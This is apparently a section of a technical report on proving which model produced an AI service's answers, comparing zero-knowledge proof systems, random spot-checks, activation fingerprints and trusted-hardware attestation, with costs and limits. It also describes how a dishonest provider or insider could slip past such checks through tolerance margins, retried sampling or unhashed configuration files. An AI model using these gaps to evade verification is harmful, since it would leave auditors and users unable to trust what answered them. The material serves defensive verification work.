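The cleanest solution is to serve the integer version. The proofs then match what users receive, but the provider has to run its service in arithmetic it would not otherwise choose. Safety evaluations also have to cover the integer version, because the floating-point original is a slightly different model from the one in the commitment. FlashProve's published benchmarks illustrate how easily a model can end up in several versions. By Razzaq's account, Anthropic proved a version of Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights and compared the cost with that of serving an 8-bit version normally. A proof about the 4-bit version would not be evidence about an answer from the 8-bit one.

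A provider could also ask for some tolerance and prove only that each token it sent scored within a small margin of the integer version's first choice. Most honest answers would then pass, but a dishonest provider could exploit the margin, because a cheaper quantized copy picks a token within it most of the time. Cai and colleagues' tests failed on such near-copies, and a margin wide enough to cover every honest rounding difference might let some of them through too. Some newer systems avoid this tradeoff by proving the floating-point arithmetic as the hardware performs it.

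## What do proofs cost, and how large a model can they cover?

Researchers can now prove inference for a model with 400 billion weights, about thirty times the limit of two years ago. The proof takes far more computing time than the answer did, and it covers only short texts.

The early systems handled much smaller models. zkLLM (Sun and colleagues, 2024) covered models with up to 13 billion weights, and dcolley's survey *Verifiable AI Inference* (2026) puts its proving time for that size at about 15 minutes. A year later, Qu and colleagues used zkGPT to prove GPT-2, a model roughly a hundred times smaller, in about 25 seconds. Another 2025 preprint, cited in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, gives 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-weight Llama-3 on one processor core, so a thousand-token answer would take about 42 hours. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training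 is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, puts the limit for earlier systems at about 13 billion weights. As recently as February 2026, Pal and colleagues used the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 to compare their method with the best zero-knowledge proof, which took about 15 times as long.

### The systems of 2026

Anthropic's FlashProve has the most detailed public figures. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) summarises its technical report, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the published code. Attestable is a start-up that announced $20 million of seed funding in August 2026. DeepProve is a system by Gailly and colleagues, most of them at the company Lagrange Labs. VerInf is an open-source system that proved the same model as FlashProve before FlashProve appeared. In the table, an H100 is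 an NVIDIA data-centre graphics processor (GPU), a DGX Spark is a small NVIDIA desktop machine, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second | Longest sequence | Proof size | Time to check | Whole computation covered? | Public code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100, 24 CPU cores | 110 in batches of 24 | 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB | 17 seconds on a CPU | Yes, for the integer version | Yes |
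| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, 31 billion weights | One H100 | 53 | 16,000 tokens | – | – | Outsiders cannot confirm it | No |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 | – | – | – | – | – | Yes, with all generated tokens | Yes |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | One DGX Spark | 0.02 | 1,000 tokens (tested) | 93.6 GB | 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores | One pass through the model | Yes |

FlashProve and VerInf are the easiest to compare because they proved the same model. VerInf needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve needs about 58 seconds for a single request of 1,024 tokens. FlashProve is almost 900 times faster, partly because it ran on an H100, which is much faster than the desktop machine used for VerInf. The proof sizes differ by a factor of about 5,000, which hardware cannot explain. Checking a VerInf proof also took longer than producing it, so the proof would have been of little use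 to a customer.

Attestable's numbers are harder to judge because the company has released nothing that outsiders could run to reproduce the speed. According to noze, the company writes that people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible and that it has solved the problem. It labels its benchmarks alpha results and describes the 16,000-token window and the rounding of matrix multiplications to whole numbers as temporary limits.

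The speed is at least plausible. Gemma 4 31B uses all of its roughly 31 billion weights for every token, while Maverick uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion. Multiplying tokens per second by weights used per token gives about 1,600 billion for Attestable and 1,900 billion for FlashProve. By this crude measure, the two systems do similar amounts of work per second on the same type of GPU, even though Attestable reports its result for a much longer sequence.

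DeepProve's public code proves every layer of its three supported model families, from turning tokens into numbers to choosing the highest-scoring next token. In the documentation, Gailly and colleagues say that proving time is sublinear in model size, meaning that it grows more slowly than the model does. The claim makes more sense for the work that proving adds, since proving a matrix product by sumcheck adds far fewer steps than computing the product takes. It can hardly include running the model, which the prover has to do anyway.

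Proofs still take much longer than inference, even though matrix products take little computation to prove. Much of the time goes to commitments, range proofs and non-linear functions. GPUs also have special circuits for multiplying low-precision numbers, which make inference much faster than the finite-field arithmetic used in proofs.

Another system, *Sable* (2026), appeared in November and aims at bit-exact inference, in which the proved computation matches the original to the last bit. It took 92 seconds to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens, or about 45 tokens per second. Each test sequence consisted of random tokens followed by 16 that the model generated. The proof also covered the rule that decides when an answer ends. The 92 seconds exclude the commitment to the weights and about 24 minutes of one-time software compilation on each machine. *Sable* does not yet have the zero-knowledge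 mode that would hide the weights, so a closed provider could not use it yet.

### FlashProve in detail

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download from Meta under a licence, so outsiders with one H100 GPU and about 290 GB of RAM can repeat the experiment. The team converted a public 4-bit copy of the weights to an integer version. They aimed for 128-bit security, which means forging a proof should take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts.

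The one-time commitment to the weights takes about 39 minutes, or less than a thousandth of a second per request when spread over 16 million requests. The provider keeps about 2.15 GB of files from this step, and each customer downloads about 6.5 MB once.

The text of a 1,024-token request takes up about 4 kilobytes, so its 18.78 MB proof is more than 4,000 times as large. A customer with a fast home connection could download the proof in a second or two, but a provider that kept the proofs for a million requests a day would need almost another 19 terabytes of storage daily.

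Checking a proof takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one, and it needs neither a GPU nor the weights. The extra threads hardly help, apparently because most of the check has to run in sequence. An auditor with many proofs would finish sooner by checking a different one on each thread, if the machine has enough memory.

The 1,024-token cap, about 750 English words, covers the prompt and the reply together. In the main test, each proof checked only the first output token, confirming that the committed model gave it the highest score. Sun reports that checking every token of the reply did not measurably change the proving time. This is probably because the prover has to work through the model's layers at every position anyway, so comparing the final scores adds little work.

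The choice of which tokens to count matters more. The speed of 110 tokens per second includes the prompt. It drops to 39.1 if only the checked reply tokens are counted, which corresponds to replies of about 360 tokens in a 1,024-token window.

### Why active weights drive the cost

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks one of them for each token. Each of these layers also has one further expert that processes every token. The model therefore uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights per token.

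An idle expert performs no multiplications or roundings to prove, so FlashProve records only the experts that ran. Proving every expert for every token would involve more than 20 times as many weights.

The saving requires two additional safeguards, and FlashProve provides both. The proof has to show that the router picked the right expert, or a provider could send tokens to whichever expert it preferred. The proof also has to hide which expert ran, since the pattern of choices would reveal something about the secret weights.

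The total number of weights still matters for memory and for the initial commitment. A batch of 24 requests contains about 24,600 tokens, which together probably use nearly every expert. The prover therefore keeps all 232 GB of weights in ordinary memory and loads them into the GPU a few layers at a time, so one GPU with 80 GB of memory is enough.

### What the overhead of 72 to 94 times means

Proving overhead is the computing time for the proof divided by the computing time for the inference. To measure the inference time, the team ran Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. They compared total GPU time, so one GPU running for eight seconds counts the same as eight GPUs running for one second.

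FlashProve takes about 223 seconds on one GPU to prove a batch of 24 requests. This is about 72 times the GPU time that vLLM needs to run the same requests, so vLLM needs roughly 3.1 GPU-seconds, or 0.4 seconds on eight GPUs. At the highest load that the team tested, the overhead rose to about 94 times because vLLM uses less GPU time per request when it processes more requests at once, not because proving got slower.

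The baseline covers only prefill, the phase in which a model reads its prompt. Prefill is efficient because the model can process all the tokens at the same time. Writing a reply takes more GPU time per token, since each new token depends on the one before. But the prover works on the finished text, so it needs about the same compute per token for the prompt and the reply.

The overhead for a real conversation would therefore be lower than 72. If reading a token takes one unit of GPU time and writing one takes w units, and if a share s of the tokens belongs to the reply, then

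overhead = 72 / (1 − s + s·w).

If writing a token takes ten times as much GPU time as reading one, and the reply makes up half of the text, the overhead would be 72 / 5.5, or about 13. The factor of ten is only an example, because the true value depends on the model and on how many users share the GPUs.

Other changes would raise the ratio. A provider might spend less on inference by serving the 4-bit weights instead of the baseline's 8-bit ones. The ratio also leaves out the prover's 24 CPU cores and large memory.

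Newer hardware could raise or lower the overhead of proving. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* describes a machine with eight newer GPUs that writes more than 1,000 tokens per second for each user. A busy service would serve many users at once on such a machine, which would take much less GPU time per token than serving one user and so make the relative overhead of proving larger. With a single user, each GPU would produce about 125 tokens per second, close to the 110 that FlashProve proves on one H100, and proving would appear to add almost no overhead. Proving might also be faster on the newer GPUs, but nobody has published a measurement for FlashProve.

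In a batch of 24, each request takes about 9.3 GPU-seconds to prove. Assuming an H100 rents for $3 an hour, proving costs a little under one cent per request, or about $7.60 per million tokens. A service with a million such requests a day would need about 108 H100s just to produce proofs.

The same calculation for Attestable's reported speed gives about $16 per million tokens of Gemma 4 31B. Phala's *Google* (2026) lists that model on a commercial service at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.46 per million output tokens. Proving every request would thus cost roughly 30 to 100 times as much as the inference, though a provider could spend less by proving only a sample. At these prices, proofs might make sense for an occasional legal or medical question, but hardly for everyday chat.

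### Speed and delay

Proofs can't keep up with a live conversation, even at a speed of 110 tokens per second, which is faster than anyone reads. That figure measures the prover's throughput on a whole batch, not how long one customer waits. Razzaq gives the speeds for three batch sizes from the project's performance guide, which are enough to calculate the waiting times.

| Requests per batch | Tokens proved per second | Time until the batch is finished | GPU time per request |
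|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | about 1 minute | 59 seconds |
| 24 | 111 | about 3 minutes 40 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 64 | 123 | about 9 minutes | 8 seconds |

Batching saves GPU time because the requests share part of the work, including the data the verifier uses to check the weight commitment. Most of the saving comes with the first 24 requests. Increasing the batch from 24 to 64 requests raises throughput by 11% but more than doubles the wait, and the guide describes the larger batch as unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory.

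More GPUs would let a provider prove more batches at once, but each customer would still wait about as long. To shorten the wait, the provider would have to split each proof across several machines. NanoZK allows this in principle because it proves each layer separately.

With FlashProve, the provider sends the answer immediately, and separate hardware later repeats the computation from the records and produces the proof. This delay is acceptable for an auditor who reviews last month's traffic. The proof is less useful against an attacker who has broken into the provider's servers, because the user may act on a malicious answer, or the answer may leak a secret, minutes before the check fails.

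### How far this is from a frontier service

The most obvious gap is in context length. The Gemma model used in Attestable's test can accept 262,144 tokens on Phala's service, which is 16 times the window Attestable can prove and 256 times the window FlashProve can prove. People use such windows for long documents, codebases, and the logs of AI agents that have worked for hours.

Longer texts also need more computation per token. In the attention step, a model compares each token with the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. *Sable* reports a rare measurement of the effect on proving time. The first proof after starting the program took 328 seconds for four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens, and 427 seconds for one sequence of 16,384. Both proofs covered the same number of tokens, so the extra 99 seconds must come mainly from comparisons between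 distant tokens.

As a cautious extrapolation from these numbers, if the time spent on attention keeps growing with the square of the length and the rest grows linearly, one proof for 262,144 tokens would take more than ten hours, nearly nine-tenths of it for attention. Memory would probably run out first. Models in which some layers attend only to nearby tokens would do better.

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers often hide it from the user. The proof has to cover all of this reasoning because the answer depends on it. Proving a 300-token answer that follows 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take as much computation as proving a 20,300-token text.

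The provider would also want to keep the reasoning secret. In FlashProve's normal procedure, the customer uses both the input and the output to check the proof. A commercial version would have to move the reasoning and the system prompt into the secret part of the statement, as NanoZK allows for its input.

A model that accepts images usually has a separate network that converts them into numbers for the language model, and the proof has to include that network too. This does not look like a fundamental obstacle, since DeepProve can already prove convolutional networks, a common type of image model. But the large language model results for FlashProve and *Sable* are for sequences of tokens, so they are no guide to how much computation it would take to prove a conversation that mixes text and images.

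Outsiders cannot calculate the proving time for the leading closed models because the providers do not disclose their sizes. The number of active weights would matter most. If FlashProve's speed fell in proportion to that number, a model with 100 billion active weights would reach about 19 tokens per second on one H100, and proving one million tokens would take almost 15 hours. A provider could easily calculate the time for its own model, but to use FlashProve it would have to reveal the number of layers and experts to its competitors.

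### Projections and production

Some published speeds are forecasts. Wang estimates how fast NanoZK would run on a GPU at GPT-2's width, but calls the estimate directional and does not claim to have achieved that speed. The estimate relies on other researchers' reports that GPUs perform the main elliptic-curve operation 15 to 30 times faster than a CPU. Those reports usually compare the GPU with a single CPU thread, whereas Wang's CPU measurements used 32, so the real gain would be considerably smaller.

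*AViD Workshop 2026* describes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois on how researchers have narrowed the gap between proving and inference over the past two years. It also describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Recent results support the claim that the gap has narrowed, since FlashProve's advance over VerInf is large even after a generous allowance for the hardware. Real-time proofs would still require lower delay and cost, and for much longer texts than anyone has proved at this scale.

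No provider appears to attach full zero-knowledge proofs to the answers of a production chat service. Anthropic describes its own work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). FlashProve so far has no connection to the company's commercial Claude models, except that Claude helped build it. Attestable's production service offers logs, according to noze, while its proofs are still in alpha. Phala does supply a signed receipt and a hardware attestation with a live model. It can do this for a model with a 262,144-token window because neither requires proving the computation itself.

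## Can cheaper checks replace a full proof?

A provider that cannot afford to prove every answer can let an auditor pick a few at random. At the end of each day, say, the provider hashes every transcript into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. A transcript contains the full input, the answer and the seed for the random draws. The auditor then picks n transcripts, and the provider has to prove each of them. If a fraction p of all answers is non-compliant, meaning that the committed model did not produce them, a random pick misses with probability 1 − p. So

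chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

With p = 1% and n = 300, the chance is about 95%. At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second, proving 300 responses of 1,024 tokens takes about 47 minutes on one H100 and costs a little over $2 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

The number of proofs an auditor needs hardly depends on the size of the service. If the service answers a million requests a day, 300 proofs cover 0.03% of them and add only about 2% to the total computing time, even at 72 times the computing time of the inference. If all 300 proofs pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the answers were non-compliant, but that could still mean almost 10,000 bad answers a day. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 proofs, or 78 hours on one H100.

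The auditor must choose which answers to check after the provider has committed to them. A provider that knew the choice in advance could run the promised model for those requests only. Without a commitment, it could wait for the choice and then replace the answer it had sent with a compliant one. The commitment also has to cover the answers that users received. A user who has kept an answer can check that the tree contains it. A missing proof has to count as a failed one, or the provider could blame a technical fault whenever the auditor picks a noncompliant answer.

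Random sampling usually misses rare, targeted departures from the declared system. Suppose an attacker inside the provider's systems alters 20 answers to one customer on a day with a million requests. The chance that a sample of 300 includes any of them is 0.6%. The auditor could sample some customers or topics more heavily, but would have to know which ones to choose. Customers can also request proofs of their most important answers after receiving them.

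Random sampling works better against a provider that wants to save money, because a cheaper model only pays off if the provider uses it often. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that a severe penalty will deter a rational provider even if each check is unlikely to catch it. If the auditor checks 0.03% of answers and each substitution saves one cent, a penalty of more than about $33 for each substituted answer caught would make cheating lose money on average.

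All of this assumes that honest answers always pass. Suppose 2% fail because the proof covers an integer version of the model, but the provider serves a floating-point one. Among 300 samples, an honest provider would have about six failures, and one that also substituted a cheaper model for 1% of requests would have about nine. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size. Telling the two providers apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction would take about 2,700 samples, nine times as many. Spot-checks therefore work much better when the proof covers the arithmetic the provider uses.

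### Proving random parts of one response

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that replaces a full proof with checks on random parts of the computation behind each response. The system comes from an independent researcher, not from Anthropic.

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights exactly as it deploys them, along with the number formats, the hidden prompts, the rule for choosing tokens and a table of permitted rounding errors. A one-time setup proof shows that the commitment is well formed. The model then answers requests in its usual floating-point arithmetic, while added software records the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and other major steps. Once the answer is complete, the provider commits to this record. A hash that depends on the record and the answer selects random pieces of the computation, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that each selected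 piece follows from its recorded inputs and the committed weights. The verifier doesn't learn the weights or which layers the proof checked.

Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so rounding errors cannot build up from layer to layer. The tolerance only has to cover one step, but a fixed percentage would still not work. Storing a number in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can change it by up to 1 part in 256. Suppose a sum contains the terms 100 and −99.9. The true result is 0.1, but if each term can change by that much, the computed result could be off by 0.78. A tolerance of 1% would reject this honestly computed result, and a tolerance wide enough to accept it would be far too loose elsewhere. Song's proofs therefore calculate the tolerance for each step from the actual numbers and the committed table. A public cap limits how much tolerance the table can allow, and the provider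 cannot loosen it afterwards.

Failed proofs of honest answers would also be a security problem. Whether rounding makes a proof fail depends on secret numbers inside the model, so failures leak information about those numbers. Song calculates that even if honest answers failed only about once in a million requests, someone who sent a million requests could learn something from the failures.

### Why 315 samples?

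The samples come from three pools: processing the input, generating the reply, and choosing tokens. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a reply of 500, generating the reply takes only about 5% of the computation, so samples drawn from a single pool would rarely include it.

By default, the system is designed to catch any response in which at least half of a pool is outside the tolerance. That share is measured by amount of computation in the computation pools and by number of tokens in the third pool. Each sample has at least a 50% chance of hitting a bad piece. Five samples would have a 97% chance of finding one, which would be enough for an auditor who chose the samples and checked many responses. But in this system a hash picks the samples, as in the Fiat–Shamir method, so a dishonest provider could change its record and try again. Song allows for 2<sup>64</sup> attempts over the lifetime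 of the service and wants the total chance of success to stay below 2<sup>−40</sup>. This takes 105 samples per pool, since 2<sup>64</sup> × 2<sup>−105</sup> = 2<sup>−41</sup>, which leaves a margin for other sources of error.

A stricter threshold needs more samples because smaller deviations are harder to detect. If 10% of a pool is bad, each sample has a 90% chance of missing the bad items, and achieving the same security takes 691 samples.

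| Threshold | Samples per pool | Samples in total | Approximate proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

An auditor can reduce the number of samples by supplying a random seed after the provider has committed to its record, because the provider then has far fewer chances to retry. For this case, Song uses 51 samples per pool (153 in total) and accepts a weaker bound of 2<sup>−20</sup>.

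The threshold also limits what a valid proof guarantees. At the default setting, a valid proof guarantees only that less than half of the computation in each pool, and fewer than half of the tokens, departed from the committed rules. A full proof would rule out smaller departures too.

Song chose one half because common ways of saving money change most of the computation. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, substituting a smaller model put 82% of the computation outside the tolerance. With 4-bit and simulated 8-bit copies of the right model, every quantized matrix product failed, and these products make up 68% of the computation. Cai and colleagues' tests of the text could not reliably detect such copies. The detailed records are essential because comparing only the results of whole layers would have flagged just 3.3% of the computation for one of the 8-bit copies.

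### What FlashProve-Next has shown so far

In Song's tests, honest runs never produced a result outside the tolerances. The first tests covered 392,928 pieces of computation from Qwen3-0.6B and a small Llama model. Later tests on newer hardware covered 1.85 million blocks from matrix products and 1.96 million other results from five models, the largest with about 30 billion weights.

But one common default setting would have made an honest provider fail its own checks. By default, PyTorch, the software library used in the first tests, lets the GPU round some partial sums to 16 bits. On Qwen3-0.6B, this pushed 2,268 of 3,024 results from two types of matrix product outside the tolerance, some by a factor of 31.

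It is therefore a slight exaggeration to say that the system leaves normal serving unchanged. Turning off the setting and computing the final scores more precisely reduced throughput by 1% to 3%. The special rule for choosing tokens reduced it by another 4% to 7% in a separate test. The first version of the recording software cut throughput by more than half. A newer version reduces it by about 1% for a single short request and 13% for eight long requests at once, measured on a model with 4 billion weights. The provider would also have to give up the standard form of speculative decoding, a popular technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

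Song has produced a full proof with 315 samples for only one model, Qwen3-0.6B. The text had 152 tokens, 116 of them hidden reasoning, and the proof took 65 minutes on a consumer GPU, about 1,000 times as long as inference. The proof file was 150 MB, and a CPU checked it in 12 seconds. A newer version, with 153 samples and a larger GPU, took nine and a half minutes, about 100 times as long as inference, and reduced the file to 8 MB. The test on the 4-billion-weight model used only six samples. For a model with 30 billion weights, Song tested one component and disclosed the pieces of the weights used in the test, so this was not a proof for a closed model.

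So far, checking only parts of a computation has not reduced the compute needed for proofs. FlashProve proves whole responses from a far larger model in less time, though on a much faster GPU. The two systems' overheads look similar, but Song understates the overhead by comparing proving with a single conversation running alone. The real advantage is that the proof covers the model as the provider serves it. To keep the total compute for proving below that for inference, Song suggests proving at most 1% of responses, which combines both kinds of spot-check.

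The author lists several open problems. The newer version needs about 100 GB of memory even for the smallest model, and nobody has yet used it to produce a complete proof for a model with 30 billion weights. The proof that nothing leaks applies to the older version, and part of the security argument for the newer one still rests on an assumption. The Lean proof checker has verified much of the underlying mathematics, but no Lean proof yet connects that mathematics to the code that builds the constraints. The rounding rules need testing on other chips, such as Google's TPUs, and on computations split across several machines.

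### Methods that reveal the weights

Other methods require far less computation from the provider, but they reveal some or all of the weights to the verifier. A provider that keeps its weights secret could therefore use them only with an auditor it trusts. Anchuri and colleagues and *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) both have the provider commit to the model's activations and reveal a few on request. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider publish a short fingerprint of the activations, which the verifier compares with its own run of the model. The simplest option is for the verifier to run the model again and compare the answers.

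| Method | What the verifier needs | Cost | Are the weights secret from the verifier? | How it handles non-determinism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve on a sample of responses | Commitment and a 6.5 MB file | About 9 GPU-seconds per proved response of 1,024 tokens | Yes | Exact proof of an integer version, so a floating-point answer may fail |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | Commitment and setup proof | About 100 times the inference for a small model | Yes | Separate tolerance for each step |
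| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | Commitment to the weights | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, 12 to check | No, each proof reveals some | Small numerical threshold |
| TensorCommitments (Baser and colleagues) | Weights and an 80.6 MB setup file, but no GPU | Adds about 1% to the inference | No | Tolerance for each checked value |
| TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues) | Weights, full text and a GPU | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus one fast run of the model | No | Error limits for the largest activations |
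| Recomputation | Weights, full text, random seed and a GPU | Up to one inference per checked response | No | Reproducible software or a tolerance |

Anchuri and colleagues treat a model as a network of neurons, each of which computes

a<sub>j</sub> = φ(Σ w<sub>ij</sub> a<sub>i</sub>)

from the activations a<sub>i</sub> of the neurons before it, the weights w<sub>ij</sub> and a fixed function φ. After the provider has committed to all the activations, the verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer. The provider reveals its inputs and weights, and the verifier repeats the calculation. The verifier then moves to one of the inputs, checks that neuron in the same way, and continues until it reaches the first layer. Checking unconnected neurons would be less reliable, because two models often behave alike in the early layers and differ mainly in the late ones.

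For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds. The older system zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof on the same machine. The new proofs are larger, at 3.4 MB instead of 183 KB, and about half of that is weights. By a rough estimate, one proof reveals 800,000 weights, so around ten thousand proofs could expose much of the model. The group suggests wrapping the check in a zero-knowledge proof but has not built this yet. It should still be much faster than proving the whole computation.

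The guarantee is also narrower, covering a provider that runs a clearly different model and submits that model's activations. The method could distinguish Llama-2-7B's chat version from the base model, although their weights are very similar. The group also tried to forge activations that would fit the right model, and none of about 3.5 million simulated path checks came close to passing. However, a single path is unlikely to detect a very small change. If only one neuron in a layer of 4,096 is wrong, the path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of detecting it. More paths would help but would make the proof larger. Anchuri and colleagues leave open whether the method can stop a provider that invents arbitrary answers and activations for a language model, and how well it works for quantized models, where rounding errors are larger.

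In Baser and colleagues' system, the verifier has the weights but doesn't have to run the model. It picks some layers, asks the provider for selected activations and recalculates them. The selection favours layers that influence the answer most but includes some at random, so the provider can't predict which layers will go unchecked. For a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, the check added 98.6 milliseconds to the provider's inference time of about 10 seconds and took the verifier 12 milliseconds. The method caught 96% of the manipulations in the group's tests, and 90% in a separate test with 4-bit quantization. Like some curve-based proof systems, it relies on a trusted setup.

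### Fingerprints and recomputation

Ong and colleagues built TOPLOC for companies that rent out computing power to run open models. The provider records the largest activations in the last layer, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. Small values often result from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, and a slightly different order of operations can turn them into exact zeros. The provider encodes the large values and their positions in a polynomial, which serves as a fingerprint and takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. For 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens, the fingerprints would take up about 3.3 gigabytes, compared with 6.7 terabytes for all the last-layer activations of a 70-billion-weight model.

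To check a fingerprint, the verifier runs the same model on the finished text. This needs only a prefill, which is up to 100 times as fast as generating the answer. The verifier then counts how many of the large values differ in magnitude, measures the smaller differences among the rest, and accepts the fingerprint if these errors stay below fixed limits. In tests with three models, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the verifier used a different type of GPU.

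Baser and colleagues found a detection rate of only 83% for TOPLOC. Their tests included manipulations they had designed to evade it, so both results can be right. A fingerprint of the last layer works well against ordinary substitutions but offers less protection against an adversary who knows how it works.

Pal and colleagues show that the evidence is much clearer when a verifier can see a model's scores for every possible next token. They added up the differences between the scores from two runs. Honest runs of the same model on a GPU differed by at most 10.91. An 8-bit copy differed by at least 3,499, and a copy trained for one more step differed by at least 471. They recommend a limit of 15 to 20 on the total difference. This fairly simple comparison can catch near-copies but, as with log probabilities, it needs reference scores from the genuine model.

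An auditor with a copy of the weights can also repeat the whole inference, which takes very little computing time for a random sample of 300 responses. The auditor needs the complete input, including any hidden prompt, and the seed for the random draws. If the provider uses software that gives identical results every time, even one different token is evidence of a departure from the claimed process. Such software can be slower, however. Song cites a system called Verde, whose reproducible operations slowed 32-bit inference on a single GPU by 58% to 98%. Without such software, the auditor has to allow for rounding differences. According to Song, a method called DiFR does this by comparing the provider's tokens with those the auditor gets from the same seed, or by comparing compressed activations. Song reports that it separates 4-bit copies from the original model almost perfectly.

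If two parties run the model and disagree, a referee can settle the dispute without repeating all the work. Both commit to their intermediate results, and the referee asks whether they agree at the halfway point. If they do, the first difference must be in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. The referee then repeats the question within that half. For a computation with a million steps, about 20 such questions narrow the dispute to a single step, which the referee can recalculate. Anchuri and colleagues include a protocol of this kind. It works only if at least one of the two parties is honest, and for a closed model both need the weights.

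Recomputation also requires the auditor to read the conversations it checks, whereas a zero-knowledge proof can hide them. Each copy of the weights gives thieves another target. A provider might reduce both risks by running the auditor's check inside a trusted execution environment that releases only the result.

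## What does trusted hardware attest, and whom must one trust?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. The processor encrypts the area's memory, switches off debugging tools, and can sign a statement, called a hardware attestation, about the code loaded there. The attestation takes very little computing time and applies to the model as the provider serves it, with floating-point arithmetic and long prompts. Because it is a signature rather than a mathematical proof, its value depends on the companies, keys and machines behind it.

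### From loaded code to a signed statement

Jin and colleagues describe the procedure for a public program f that takes an input x and a secret s, such as a set of weights, and returns a response r.

1. The operator loads f into a TEE, and the platform records a hash of it, called the measurement m.
2. The program receives s and x and computes r.
3. The program calculates d = H(x, r) and asks the platform for an attestation.
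4. The platform signs m and d together, using a key that it keeps out of the operator's reach.
5. The verifier checks the signature, compares m with the measurement it expected, and compares d with its own hash of x and r.

The signing key comes with a certificate signed by another key, and so on up to a root key that the platform's maker publishes, such as Intel for TDX processors or Amazon for Nitro cloud machines. The verifier can work out the expected measurement by building the program from its source code and hashing the result.

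The program has to be public, or at least open to the verifier, because the platform signs whatever value of d the program outputs. Someone has to read the code to confirm that d is the hash of the real input and response.

In simulated attacks by Jin and colleagues, changing one line of the program altered the measurement in all 10 trials, and the verifier caught all 200 changes to the attestation or the response. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5, compared with 17 seconds to check a FlashProve proof. But the program in these tests called GPT-5.1 through an external service, so the attestation showed which program sent the request, not which weights produced the response. The model must also run inside the TEE for the attestation to cover its weights.

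The verifier also needs to know that an attestation is new. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's review of a system that Meta built to summarise private messages. Attestations in the version the firm examined contained no timestamp or random number from the user's device, so an attacker who had broken into one TEE could have saved its attestation and keys and used them to impersonate a genuine server indefinitely. Meta fixed this before launch by tying each attestation to a random number from the user's connection.

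### Weights that the verifier never sees

The measurement identifies the program but usually not the weights, which are loaded later as data. *Attestable Audit* (2026) uses an open-source inference server that hashes the secret weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the attestation. The verifier trusts this hash because they trust the server's code, which they can read.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies the same idea to individual answers. The program hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the hash for every request. For each answer, the TEE signs a record that ties this hash to the system prompt, the input, the output and a random number from the verifier. The signed record is evidence that the committed model produced the output.

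The provider can hash a secret random number along with the weights, as in an ordinary commitment, so that a thief cannot use the published hash to confirm that a stolen copy is genuine.

More seriously, anything the program loads without hashing can change the answers unnoticed. Trail of Bits found such a gap in WhatsApp's system, which read some configuration files after the platform took its measurement. A malicious insider could have used them to load extra code, and the attestation would still have looked valid. A small file of fine-tuning changes or a steering vector could change a language model's answers in the same way. Anthropic's original plan for limiting Fable 5 included both techniques, and a hash of the main weights alone would not have revealed either. The attested program therefore has to hash every file and setting that affects the output, or refuse to load it.

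Closed providers also keep much of their serving software secret and change it often. One solution is for an auditor to read the code under a confidentiality agreement and publish the measurements it has approved. The auditor must also check that the program file matches the source code. The surest way is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file.

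### Confidential computing on GPUs

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how NVIDIA extends a TEE from the main processor to two recent generations of its data-centre GPUs. An Intel or AMD processor first isolates a confidential virtual machine from the rest of the server. The GPU has a built-in identity key and starts only with firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Software in the virtual machine and firmware on the GPU then agree on an encryption key, so anyone watching the connection between the two chips sees only encrypted data. The GPU also switches off its performance counters, which could reveal what it is computing, and blocks remote-management tools from reading customer data.

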